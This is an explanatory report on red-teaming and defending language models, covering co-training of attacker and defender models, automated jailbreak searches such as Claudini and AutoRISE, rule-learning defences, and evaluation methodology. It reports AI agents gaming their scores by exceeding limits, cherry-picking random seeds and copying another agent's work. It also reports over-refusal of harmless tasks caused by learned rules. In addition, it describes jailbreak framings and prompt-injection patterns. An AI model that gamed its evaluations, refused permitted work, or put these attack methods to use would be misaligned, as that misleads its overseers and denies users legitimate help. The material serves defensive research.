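Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a single model as both attacker and defender. When instructed to attack, the model rewrites a seed request, making the intent harder to see if the request is harmful and making it look suspicious if it is harmless. The same model, with the same weights, then answers the rewritten request under an instruction to defend. Each role reasons in private, and the opponent sees only the final text. Classifiers decide whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and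 whether it was a refusal. The defender is rewarded for avoiding harmful content and for refusing only harmful requests. The attacker's game reward is the negative of the defender's, so the game is zero-sum.

The team uses that structure to prove a guarantee about Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Responses score between −1 and 1, with unsafe responses below 0 and a plain refusal at exactly 0. At equilibrium, every possible prompt gets a response that scores at least 0. If some prompt drew a response below 0, the attacker would use such a prompt, and the defender's average score would be negative. The defender could then raise its average to 0 by refusing everything, so the pair would not be at equilibrium.

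The proof is sound, but a developer can rely on it only to a limited extent. "Safe" means safe according to the reward model. The proof also holds only if the attacker can find any prompt that works, whereas a trained attacker may keep using a few tricks, or the attacker and defender may cycle between strategies without reaching equilibrium. Both models' rewards can level off while untried prompts still succeed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice and present the theorem as a reason to train both roles together.

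Self-play does not need a second model, but the model has to generate an attack as well as a response at each step. Training took about 44–48% longer than training a defender alone.

Paulus and colleagues object to sharing weights between the attacker and the defender. They argue that a model that writes harmful attacks when suitably prompted is unsafe to deploy as the defender. The two roles also push the shared weights in opposite directions, and the model may end up refusing to attack. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models and updates both at every step. OpenAI's GPT-Red also uses separate models for the attacker and the defenders.

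AdvGame also drops the zero-sum reward. If the attacker wins whenever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal. Self-RedTeam partly has this problem. A classifier would probably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, so a defender that produced it in response to a harmful request would lose the reward for refusing. AdvGame gives the attacker the narrower task of making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful.

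In each round the attacker writes two versions of a seed request, and the defender answers each version twice. A judge then compares the two answers to each version, preferring the more helpful one if the seed is harmless and the better deflection, meaning safe information on a related subject, if it is harmful. The judge also compares the attacker's two versions by the answers they received, with the preferences swapped, and a version that changes the meaning of the seed loses automatically. Training makes each winner more likely relative to its loser. Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because language models compare two answers more reliably than they score one.

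In AdvGame's idealised form, the defender's best response to any prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker uses that prompt, so a defender that could train on every possible prompt would need no attacker. Since that is impossible, the attacker's practical role is to choose the training data. Every form of co-training and self-play therefore depends on the defender generalising from the prompts its attacker happened to find. AdvGame narrows the range of those prompts further by penalising both models for drifting from their starting versions, which keeps the attacks in readable language. Paulus and colleagues leave unreadable suffixes, such as those GCG produces, to filters that flag improbable text.

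### How the co-trained defenders compare

*Learning to Attack and Defend* compares the three methods on the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each ASR below is the share of prompts in a fixed collection that led the model to produce harmful content. WildJailbreak and XSTest also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the last two columns give the share of these that the model answered.

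| Defender | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | WildGuardTest ASR | WildJailbreak answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
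| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

AdvGame has the best safety figures, tying with AdvGRPO on HarmBench and leading on the other three collections. But its defender fails to answer nearly one in five of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with fewer than one in twenty for the base model. AdvGRPO's defenders answer as many of these requests as the base model when trained with the 7B attacker, and almost as many otherwise, but they let through two to four times as many WildJailbreak prompts as AdvGame. Which method is better depends on how much refusals of harmless requests would harm the developer's users.

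Self-RedTeam does poorly here except on WildJailbreak. The figures for both it and AdvGame come from the AdvGame paper, so a competing team produced the Self-RedTeam results. In their own paper on Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues report that it reduced ASR by up to 95% on models that had already had safety training, though this was the best result across five models and 14 benchmarks. They also found self-play more effective than training the same models on a static set of attacks.

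All four safety columns are static evaluations, so they give little indication of what a new search for attacks would find in the finished defenders. They are still useful evidence of generalisation, because the prompts came from sources other than the training attacker. Paulus and colleagues report that AdvGame also resists strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models. The AdvGRPO team tested its defenders only on fixed collections of prompts.

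The larger attacker seems to have produced a more robust AdvGRPO defender, and the team concludes that stronger attackers make stronger defenders. But each result comes from one training run. The defender trained with the larger attacker also answered fewer of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak (88.8% against 95.6%), so some of the improvement may just be greater caution.

To find out which parts of the method matter, the team removed them one at a time and trained each variant three times for 300 steps. The full method had an average attack success rate of 21.8% on WildJailbreak, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points between runs. The average rose to 32.1% without the attacker's head start (standard deviation 16.9) and to 30.4% without separate treatment of the reward channels (standard deviation 14.9). With only three runs per variant and such a wide spread, one bad run could have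 raised either average a lot. The parts may matter mainly because they make a bad run less likely. XSTest compliance stayed between 95.6% and 96.9%, so no variant lowered its attack success rate by refusing many more harmless requests.

Switching between the models after every step gave an ASR of 22.9% on WildJailbreak, little different from switching every ten steps. Paulus and colleagues criticise alternation as inefficient and potentially unstable, but they are referring to procedures that finish training one model before starting on the other. Switching every ten steps is much more frequent. AdvGRPO's runs were all stable, even though they used GRPO, which Paulus and colleagues had found unstable in their own setting.

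### When the attacker knows only a few tricks

The attacker determines the defender's training data, so a repetitive attacker leaves gaps in the defender's training. In AdvGRPO, the attackers became very repetitive. Given a request for help with identity theft or a fake news story, they nearly always framed it as part of a thriller or crime novel and varied only the wording. This happened because the training reward reinforces whatever framing already works and gives no bonus for finding a different one.

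The team tried two remedies to keep the attacker's wording varied. One adds a bonus when the attacker's next-token probabilities become too concentrated, and the other rebalances the training updates to keep that concentration steady. After 200 steps, the team sampled eight attacks per goal from each attacker and scored how much they differed in meaning, with higher scores for more variety. With no remedy, the score was 0.30 and the ASR was 83.9%. The bonus raised the score to 0.34 but cut the ASR to 73.4%, while rebalancing barely changed either figure. The team read the attacks and found that the bonus had replaced some of the novels with screenplays, documentaries and training courses, but the attacks still placed the harmful request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. Rewarding new strategies might work better than rewarding varied wording, but the team hasn't tested this.

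The narrow attacker may explain why AdvGRPO's defenders did relatively badly on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that users had circulated and that differ in style. Even with the larger attacker, 24% of those prompts worked, compared with 1.7% on WildGuardTest. The team proposes adding jailbreaks from outside sources to the defender's training, which would combine co-training with ordinary patching.

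These diversity measurements come from attackers trained against a frozen GPT-4.1, so they don't show how diversity changes when the defender also trains. Liu and colleagues compared the two setups. Against a fixed defender, the attacker drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever seed it received. In self-play, where the defender learned to resist each theme, the attacks were 17.8% more semantically diverse. Training the defender can therefore push the attacker to try different attacks. This might not have helped AdvGRPO much, because its co-training started with an attacker that had already gone through the narrowing stage.

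### Learning after deployment

Outsiders will eventually try attacks that the attacker used in training never tried, however varied it was. Some defences therefore keep changing after deployment. For example, in *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues proposed taking a few examples of a newly observed jailbreak, generating many variants, and training an input filter on them.

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, leave the weights of every model alone and store written rules instead. Their system, SED, protects an agent in a loop:

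1. When a request arrives, SED searches its library for up to three relevant rules, together with any broader rules that cover them, and adds these to the agent's system prompt.
2. The agent carries out the task.
3. A judge reads the full record of what the agent did. If it finds no harm, nothing changes.
4. If it finds harm, SED stores the episode and writes up to three new rules that would have prevented it. Each rule states when it applies, what to look for and how to respond.
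5. SED files the new rules in a tree, merging duplicates and writing a general rule above a family of specific ones.

One rule came from an episode in which a prompt set up a fictional "developer mode" without content restrictions. Under this rule, the agent should reject the fiction and do only the harmless task inside it, if there is one.

SED's results look strong. On AgentDojo, it reduced the share of injections that achieved the attacker's aim from 49.0% to 0.42% for an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before. The best of the four rival defences allowed 3.7%. Le and colleagues also ran two automated jailbreak searches, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which revise their prompts according to the defended agent's replies, with a fixed query budget per goal. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98.0% of HarmBench goals without a defence, 97.9% with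 Llama Guard 3 and 17.8% with SED. For X-Teaming, the figures were 50.0%, 39.9% and 7.8%. The agents on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 resisted better without a defence, and SED reduced the success rates of both searches to between 7% and 11%.

SED defends better with rules than with only a memory of past attacks. When it only recalled earlier episodes, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 42.3% of goals. Turning the episodes into rules cut this to 28.1%, and organising the rules into a tree cut it to 17.8%.

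The comparison with other defences is uneven, though, because SED started each benchmark with an empty library and learned from the same attacks it was scored on, while the other defences stayed fixed. One check partly addresses this. The researchers froze the library after 100 goals and let X-Teaming continue against a GLM-5.2 agent. X-Teaming succeeded on 13.4% of goals over the whole stream, compared with 9.4% when SED kept learning and 23.4% with no defence. So the early rules still helped with later goals, although the attack method and benchmark stayed the same.

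A tougher test would use an attacker who knows about the memory. AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming react to replies, but nobody redesigned them to exploit SED. Such an attacker might word a request so that the library search misses the relevant rule, or try to plant a misleading lesson. Le and colleagues cite work in which poisoned memories compromised self-evolving agents across sessions. They also record failures in which the right rule was in the prompt but the agent did the harmful thing anyway.

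SED's rules can make an agent refuse legitimate tasks. When a library built from harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step misuse, was applied to harmless ones, the agent's score fell from 66.9% to 64.7% and over-refusal rose from 0% to 5.1%. Letting SED continue to learn on the harmless tasks lowered the score to 63.1%. Some of those tasks had a legitimate goal but involved steps that look harmful in isolation, so the judge marked them as failures, and the resulting rules then blocked similar tasks.

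SED takes little money or computing because nobody retrains a model. It needs roughly one extra reading of each completed episode by the judge, plus some writing when an attack succeeds. In a test on coding tasks, 1,424 episodes led to 96 findings of harm and 23 rules. The defended agent used fewer tokens than an undefended one because it refused harmful tasks early instead of working through them. This saving would be smaller for a developer whose users are mostly honest, since fewer of their tasks would be harmful.

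SED's more serious drawback is that it writes a rule only after an attack has done harm, so the rule comes too late for whoever met that attack first. The rule then helps only if a later attack is similar enough for the library search to match the two. SED also depends on its judge, which in these experiments was the same base model as the agent, called separately. If an attack gets past both the agent and the judge, SED stores nothing and the same attack can work again.

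## How a closed-loop evaluation is structured

Patching, co-training and learning after deployment all leave a developer with a series of versions of a defence. To find out whether each version is harder to break than the one before, the developer has to attack them all under the same conditions. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Fix the threat model and the success test. Set the search budget for each goal and choose the judge. Split the goals into a development set and a final set, and keep the final set away from everyone who works on the defence.
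2. Freeze the current version of the defence and number it. Record everything that affects its behaviour, including the model's weights, the system prompt, the filters and their thresholds.
3. Search for attacks on the frozen version, using only the development goals and the agreed budget. Save every input, response and verdict, including the failures.
4. Confirm the successful attacks by repeating them and checking the judge's verdicts, then group them by the weakness they exploit.
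5. Revise the defence to remove one or more of those weaknesses.
6. Freeze and number the revised version, attack it, and measure how often it refuses legitimate requests.
7. Stop if the results meet a rule that the team wrote before the first search. Otherwise return to step 4 with the new findings.
8. Run one final test on the last version, with goals, attack methods and, if possible, a judge that played no part in the earlier steps. Publish the result whatever it is.

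Step 3 is a loop in which the attack changes between attempts while the defence stays the same, so the result applies to one numbered version of the defence. If a developer adjusted a filter halfway through, the attack success rate (ASR) would not measure either the old filter or the new one. Steps 4 to 7 form a larger loop in which the defence changes. In the final test, the attacker can still adapt to the defence, but the developer is no longer allowed to change it in response. A developer who does so has used the final goals for development and needs new ones for the next test.

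The team chooses its success test first, because choosing it afterwards would let the team pick the more flattering figure. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) ran 945 battles in which one language model tried to make another break a rule, for instance by accepting a weak conference paper or revealing a password. The attackers won 108 battles (11.4%) by the main test, which mostly checked particular fields of the output. When the team instead searched the complete output of the same saved battles for forbidden text, and so also counted refusals that quoted it, the attackers had 152 wins (16.1%).

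The stopping rule also has to be set first. A team might decide to stop after six versions, or earlier if the full search breaks fewer than 5% of goals on two versions in a row and over-refusal stays under 2%. Without a rule, developers are likely to stop when they see a good result, which may be due to luck. Suppose five versions of a defence are equally weak, each with a 20% chance of failing on any given goal. If each is tested on 100 goals, the lowest of the five measured failure rates will average about 15%. A low rate can also mean that the search has stopped working, so the rule should require evidence that it still works.

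### Confirming and grouping the findings

Some of the attack successes that a search records are accidental. Jain and colleagues also held a competition in which participants' attacker and defender programs fought 18,422 battles, all using the same underlying model. Attackers had 4,277 recorded wins, but in 838 of these the defending program had crashed, timed out or returned an error. A developer who tried to patch those 838 failures as jailbreaks would have been fixing software faults. Not counting them as wins lowered the ASR from 23.2% of battles to 18.7%.

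Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, set a stricter standard for what counts as a finding. Their system, AHA, uses AI agents to search for attacks on Claude Code and Codex, two products that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Before AHA writes an attack, one agent records a hypothesis about why it should work and what observation would refute that explanation. Another agent later compares the record of the attack with the hypothesis and labels it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. A hypothesis becomes a finding only after at least three confirmations, including at least one successful attack, and only if

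(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6.

Three confirmations and one refutation give 4/6, or 0.67, which passes, but a second refutation lowers this to 4/7, or 0.57, which fails. In AHA, the hypothesis comes before the attack, so it cannot be an explanation made up after a lucky success.

Mao and colleagues describe six routine edits to a software project's settings that together removed its security scan. The text of this attack would work only on that project, so AHA records the general weakness instead, that individually harmless edits can together remove a control. Across 18 combinations of benchmark, agent and model, AHA confirmed 117 findings in eight families, such as false claims of authorisation and harm split across several steps. Knowing the weakness lets a developer add a missing authorisation check, for example, instead of blocking one wording after another.

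Grouping similar attacks also saves queries. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* sorted attacks into subcategories by similarity and kept only effective ones to represent each subcategory. It could then test many combinations of defences without running every attack on every combination.

### Replay, re-run and redesign

In step 6 the developer can attack the revised version in three ways, which differ in where the inputs come from.

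| Retest | Inputs sent to the new version | If they succeed | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Saved inputs that broke the old version | The patch missed a known attack | New wordings may still work |
| Re-run | Inputs that the same search finds afresh against the new version | An attacker can beat the patch without changing method | Another method may still work |
| Redesign | Inputs from a search changed to suit the new defence | An attacker who studies the patch can beat it | Someone may find a better redesign |

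In an invented example, an automated attack search succeeds on 60 of 100 goals against version 1 of a defence. The developer patches the defence and tests version 2 with the same goals, judge and budget per goal. Replaying the attacks found against version 1 succeeds on 3 goals, running the same search again on version 2 succeeds on 35, and running a redesigned search succeeds on 52.

A developer who only replayed the old attacks would report that the per-goal ASR had fallen from 60% to 3%. In the re-run, an attacker using the same method finds working inputs for 35 goals, 25 fewer than before, so the patch does help against that attacker. But an attacker who adapts their method to the patch succeeds on 52 goals, so most of the improvement in the replay came from blocking particular inputs.

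Comparing 60 with 52 isn't quite fair either, because version 1 faced the original search and version 2 faced the redesigned one. The developer should also run the redesigned search on version 1. If it succeeded on 75 goals, the patch would have reduced that search's successes by 23, rather than the 8 implied by the first comparison.

Replay needs its own baseline because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an attack that worked once may fail the next time even if nobody has changed the defence. Jain and colleagues saved the inputs from 62 successful battles and sent each sequence three times to each of three models. A sequence worked in 67.2% of trials on the model it had originally beaten and in 11.8% on the other two. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) found even lower repeat success rates on models that their automated attack search had targeted.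 Individual prompts succeeded again only about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

In the invented example, a reproduction rate of 67% would mean that about 40 of the 60 saved attacks still worked on version 1, so the replay result would be a fall from 40 to 3. At 29%, only about 17 would still work, so a developer without a baseline could report a large improvement from a patch that did nothing.

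Replaying saved attacks takes little effort, however, and developers should do it for every later version, because a new revision can undo an earlier repair. But replaying old attacks is no substitute for searching for new ones. Mao and colleagues wrote a patch for each family of weaknesses that AHA had found, such as a check on authorisation before a privileged action. With all the patches in place, the ASR on one benchmark fell by an average of 41.11 points, to 36.67% for Claude Code and 33.33% for Codex. The patched agents also did 14.44 points better than agents behind Llama Guard 3. But the team only replayed AHA's attacks and never ran AHA on the patched agents, so these figures correspond to the 3 in the invented example. The comparison with Llama Guard also favours the patches, because the team designed them around the weaknesses that these attacks exploit.

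Jain and colleagues retested a patch with live attacks. The patch was one paragraph added to the defending model's instructions, telling it to trust the original material over later additions that contradicted it. Claude Opus 4.6 then attacked three models in six scenarios, winning 110 of 270 battles without the paragraph and 70 of 270 with it.

The effect varied widely between scenarios. In two scenarios where the attacker faked someone's authority, its wins fell from 13 to 0 and from 10 to 0, out of 45 battles each. In a scenario where the model had to protect another user's password, the attacker won 18 of 45 battles in both conditions. The paragraph deals with contradictory additions, so it had little relevance there. The test re-ran the attacker with the same instructions in both conditions, so the attacker had to discover any change in the defence from the replies. A redesigned attacker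 would have known about the paragraph from the start.

A re-run also requires attack software that still works, and many published methods don't have it in a common form. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns jailbreak papers into runnable modules and tests them all with the same procedure and judge. The reproduced attacks' ASRs differed from the published ones by 0.26 percentage points on average, although positive and negative differences can cancel out in such an average. The attacks' effectiveness varied greatly between models, so the paper recommends testing a defence with a small but diverse set of attacks.

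### Automating the redesign with Claudini

Redesign takes the most work of the three, because somebody has to understand the new defence and build an attack against it. Tramèr and colleagues thought no automated tool could replace a person in this work. *Claudini*, first released in March 2026, gives much of it to coding agents, language models that write and run programs.

The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, starts with the code and results of more than 30 earlier attack methods. In each round it reads the existing results, writes a new method, runs it with a fixed amount of compute, and uses the score to plan the next one. The score is a loss like GCG's, so lower is better. The agent writes the algorithm that searches for a jailbreak rather than the jailbreak itself, so it can change how the search works, while GCG and PAIR change only the prompt.

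One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI filter that labels messages safe or unsafe. The agent developed its attack methods on a single harmful query, with little computing power, to keep each test quick. The team then tested the methods on 40 other queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 300 times as much computing power per attack. In the table, I-GCG, MAC and TAO are earlier methods, and ASR (attack success rate) is the share of the 40 queries on which the attack fooled the filter.

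| Method | Held-out ASR | Held-out loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's best method, run 2 | 80% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Agent's best method, run 1 | 75% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| I-GCG | 48% | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| MAC | 40% | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| TAO | 30% | 1.23 | 0.01 |

The earlier methods fitted the training query almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. Someone who picked a method by its training loss would have chosen TAO, which has the lowest held-out ASR in the table. The two runs worked independently and produced quite different algorithms, so the gain does not depend on one lucky idea. Forty queries is a small sample, but the gap is too wide to be an accident of sampling, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (roughly 65–90% for the 80% result and 33–63% for I-GCG's).

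In the other main experiment, the agents developed methods on three open models by trying to make them output random sequences of tokens. The team then used these methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best ones succeeded in all 50 held-out tests, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after its settings were automatically tuned. Each injection only had to make the model print one fixed word, which is easier than getting an assistant to send someone's files to a stranger. Nobody had adapted the methods to Meta-SecAlign, so the result shows that the agents had built a better general-purpose search. The experiment on the OpenAI filter comes closer to redesigning an attack for a particular defence, since the agent worked against the filter itself. Nobody revised the defence and attacked it again in either experiment.

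The agents also gamed the score. After about 95 versions in the first run against the filter, the agent had run out of real improvements. It lengthened the suffix beyond the permitted size, tried many random seeds to find a favourable one, and started each search from the best suffix of the previous one. These tricks greatly reduced the training loss but did not work on the held-out queries.

An agent running on GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that testing on held-out targets of the same type could not reveal. The input was longer than the random sequence the model had to produce, so the agent put the sequence into the starting input. This gave a held-out loss of 0.04, far better than the 0.26 of Opus 4.6's best method. Against Meta-SecAlign, however, the shortcut did worse than the best tuned earlier method. The final test of a search should therefore include a different kind of task as well as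 new examples of the old one. Runs also need separate workspaces for their results to count as independent. The same agent once noticed a Claude agent working on the same computers and began copying its solutions, so the team had to stop the run and rewind it.

*Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least survive attacks from such a system. That is a reasonable minimum for a developer testing its own model, though an outsider with only chat access cannot run the white-box method directly. Passing would still leave many attacks untested. The method searches only for short strings of tokens, so it would miss an attack that depends on a plausible story told over several messages. The agents also mostly recombined existing ideas. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best training loss on the random-token task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full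 library.

### Redesign without access to the weights

AutoRISE, the search system that Gautam and colleagues built, applies a similar idea to models that the attacker can only query. A coding agent edits a program that writes jailbreak prompts. The agent cannot edit the testing software, the targets or the judges. Every cycle runs for five minutes, and three models from different companies judge the results by majority vote. The score is

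S = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + harm categories covered + targets covered),

with every part between 0 and 1. The success rate here is per attempt. If an edit raises the score above the previous cycle's, the agent keeps it, and otherwise it reverts to the earlier program. The other four parts discourage the agent from producing endless versions of one successful prompt. A single noisy comparison decides each edit, though, so the agent will sometimes keep a change that was merely lucky.

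Gautam and colleagues measured how much it helps an attack agent to be able to rewrite its search program. They started three agents from the same program and gave each 30 cycles against GPT-4.1. One agent could change only numerical settings, and in cycles 18 to 30 its attacks succeeded on 46% of attempts. Another could also add new prompt templates, and reached 64%. The third could rewrite any part of the program, and reached 79%. An evaluator who only retunes an old search for each new defence may therefore miss many successful attacks, although the team made this comparison on just one target model.

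The team also kept 200 successful prompts from a longer run against four models and tested them on five models that were not used in that run. These prompts had an average ASR of 40.0%, against 23.0% for the best existing collection, with results ranging from 88% on GPT-4.1-mini to 3% on GPT-5.2. This is a static evaluation of how well the attacks transfer, because the team did not adapt the prompts to the new models. A new AutoRISE run against GPT-5.2 might do much better than 3%. The two longer runs that produced the team's published prompt collections cost $116 together and took about 15 hours, so a developer could feasibly repeat such a search for every version.

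Most of AHA's design serves to keep discovery separate from the final test. File permissions let its search agents read the discovery cases but not the held-out ones. The software also checks a digital fingerprint of the judge's instructions and won't run if anyone has edited them. Discovery lasts at most 100 rounds, after which AHA freezes its list of findings. A model then picks one finding for each held-out case and writes a single attack based on it, with no feedback or second try.

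Averaged over three benchmarks and both agents, 47.0% of these attacks succeeded. The best rival search, an attack program developed with AutoRISE, reached 32.8% under the same rules. Part of AHA's lead probably came from the models that ran it, since AHA's researcher used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 while most rivals generated their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. When Mao and colleagues also ran AHA on Qwen-3.7-Max, against one target model, it tied with the best of four rivals on one benchmark and led by about 11 points and 1 point on the other two. The benchmarks' own published attacks, used without any search, averaged about 37% on the same held-out cases, which is higher than any rival search.

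Keeping held-out cases separate from discovery proved useful when Mao and colleagues removed parts of AHA to see which ones mattered. Every ten rounds, an agent called the critic checks the findings for gaps and signs of gaming. In one setting, removing the critic hardly changed the success rate during discovery, from 74.00% to 72.46%, but lowered the rate on held-out cases from 75.56% to 57.78%. Without the held-out cases, the critic would have seemed useless. The effect was smaller elsewhere, with an average loss of about 6 points across all settings.

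AHA's held-out test allows one attempt per case, so it measures how well old findings carry over to new cases. An attacker who could retry would probably succeed more often, so developers should also run a full search on the held-out goals in the final test of a defence.

### Settings that change the result

Two evaluators can follow the same eight steps and still get different figures for the same defence, because the steps leave several settings open. One setting is the state in which each search begins. A search can start fresh, from the same initial state for every version of the defence, or start warm, with saved attacks, notes or trained weights from attacking earlier versions.

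Fresh starts make the versions easier to compare. Warm starts are closer to what a persistent attacker would do, but version 5 then faces a more experienced attacker than version 1 did. If the ASR stays at 40%, the defence may have improved just as fast as the attacker. A warm start can also hold a search back if the search keeps returning to ideas that the latest patch has blocked. A developer with the resources should run both and report them separately.

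Whether the attacker can remember its earlier attempts within a search can matter even more. In a small experiment, Jain and colleagues gave attackers up to 15 attempts per battle. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while those without this memory won none. In the team's main set of 945 battles, where attackers had this memory, they succeeded on the first attempt in only 0.3% of battles and within 15 attempts in 11.4%. The success rate was still rising when the battles ended, so it could have been higher with more attempts.

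Results also depend on whether the defender remembers earlier attempts. In the main experiments, the defending model saw each attempt as a new conversation, as it would if an attacker kept opening new chats. In a separate comparison, attackers won 31 of 54 battles against this kind of defender and 17 of 54 against one that remembered. When the attacker was told that the defender would remember, so that it could plan for a continuous conversation, it won only 8 of 54. The samples are small, but the redesigned attack did worse than the one it replaced, so evaluators should keep running the old search alongside the new one and count a goal as broken if either succeeds.

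Every version should be tested with the same search budget. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* gave attacks the same number of queries after adding a defence as before. Equal queries don't guarantee equal effort, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, because attacks also use computation for helper models, gradients and long responses. An evaluator should record this computation as well. Adding attackers also increases the search budget. Jain and colleagues found that three attacker models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they had three times as many battles. If a developer used one attacker on version 1 and three on version 2, the new version could look worse just because it faced more attempts.

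The attacker, the target model and the judge all introduce random variation. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds a fourth source, the defence, which earlier studies had left out. To measure the combined effect, an evaluator has to repeat the whole search with different random seeds. Resending the successful prompts measures only how reliably those prompts work, not whether another search would have found them.

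The number of goals limits what any result can show. Jain and colleagues report Wilson intervals, a standard way of putting a margin of error on a proportion. When no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% interval is

3.84 / (n + 3.84).

Zero successes in 5 trials is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%, and zero in 60 with a rate as high as 6%. An evaluator needs about 380 trials without a success to bring the limit down to 1%. Repeated attempts on the same goal aren't independent trials, so 60 goals with ten attempts each are much less informative than 600 goals with one attempt each. These limits apply only to the attack the evaluator ran, and a better attack could still succeed far more often.

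Differences between versions are even harder to establish. In the invented example, the original search broke 60 goals on version 1 and the redesigned search broke 52 on version 2. If the two tests had used separate samples of 100 goals, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of about 22 points to a rise of about 6. Because both used the same goals, the evaluator can also count how many changed in each direction. If 10 goals became safe and 2 became breakable, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. If 24 became safe and 16 became breakable, the net change would still be 8 goals, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 27% of the time.

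## When the search fails but the weakness remains

If a search finds jailbreaks for 60 goals against version 1 of a defence and only 5 against version 2, the revision may have removed most of the weaknesses. It may also have disrupted the search, so that the search misses inputs that would still succeed. The measured attack success rate (ASR) would be the same under either explanation, so a developer who keeps every revision that lowers it will keep some that only disrupt the search.

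The best-studied form of this problem is gradient masking, in which a defence leaves the attacker without useful gradients although inputs that fool the model still exist. A one-dimensional example shows how it works. Suppose an attacker can change an input by any amount x between 0 and 1, and succeeds if the model's loss L(x) reaches 1. Before training, L(x) = 2x. A gradient search starts at x = 0, finds that the loss rises to the right, and succeeds once it reaches x = 0.5. After training, the curve is

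L(x) = 0 for x up to 0.6,
L(x) = 10(x − 0.6) for x from 0.6 to 0.8,
L(x) = 10(1 − x) for x from 0.8 to 1.

The slope at the start is now zero, so the search never moves, however many steps it is given. But every x between 0.7 and 0.9 still succeeds, and an attacker who picked x at random would hit that range one time in five. An attacker who started the gradient search at a random point would land on the sloping part 40% of the time and could climb from there. At least one of ten random starts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%.

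The training helped a little, shrinking the vulnerable part of the range from a half to a fifth. The original search, however, always found a failure before training and never found one afterwards.

### How image defences disabled the attacks on them

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine image defences from 2018. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The team defeated six of these completely and the seventh on 45% of images. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the team could not disprove their designers' claims.

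One of the seven, thermometer encoding, rewrites the brightness of each pixel as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. The jump from zero to one has no usable gradient. The designers wrote a gradient attack for encoded images, trained a network against it, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and his co-authors attacked the same network using a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

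The designers' own results had contained a warning. Attack images computed on a different network had cut accuracy to 67%, which was lower than attacks with full access to the defended network had achieved. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it.

Another of the seven defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers said it was computationally impossible to attack the full range of random changes, and reported 32.8% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried. Athalye and his co-authors averaged the gradient over many random changes and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

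A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, without anyone intending it. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied an Inception v3 network that another team had trained against a one-step attack. Such an attack measures the slope of the loss at the original image and takes one large step in that direction. Training can make this attack fail either by making the network robust to all nearby images or by bending the loss close to the original image, so that the slope there points the wrong way. The table gives the share of photographs that each network mislabelled.

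| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, computed on the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on a different network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Small random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Under the attack used in training, the trained network's error rate was only 4.6 points higher than on unaltered photographs. Adding a small random step before the gradient step raised its error rate to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it to 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide for the first step than a random direction. The slopes were flat in the example above, but here the average gradient was larger than in the ordinary network. The loss curved so sharply that the gradient was little guide to the loss further from the image.

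Tramèr and colleagues also tried the attack images on other networks. Images computed on the ordinary network made Inception v4 mislabel 39.2% of photographs, compared with 31.1% for images computed on the trained network. So training had made the attack produce weaker images, in addition to any resistance the network had gained.

To try to fix the weakness, the team added the random step to the attack and trained again, using a network that reads handwritten digits. The network correctly classified more than 90% of the improved attack's images, but its accuracy under a 20-step search was 18%.

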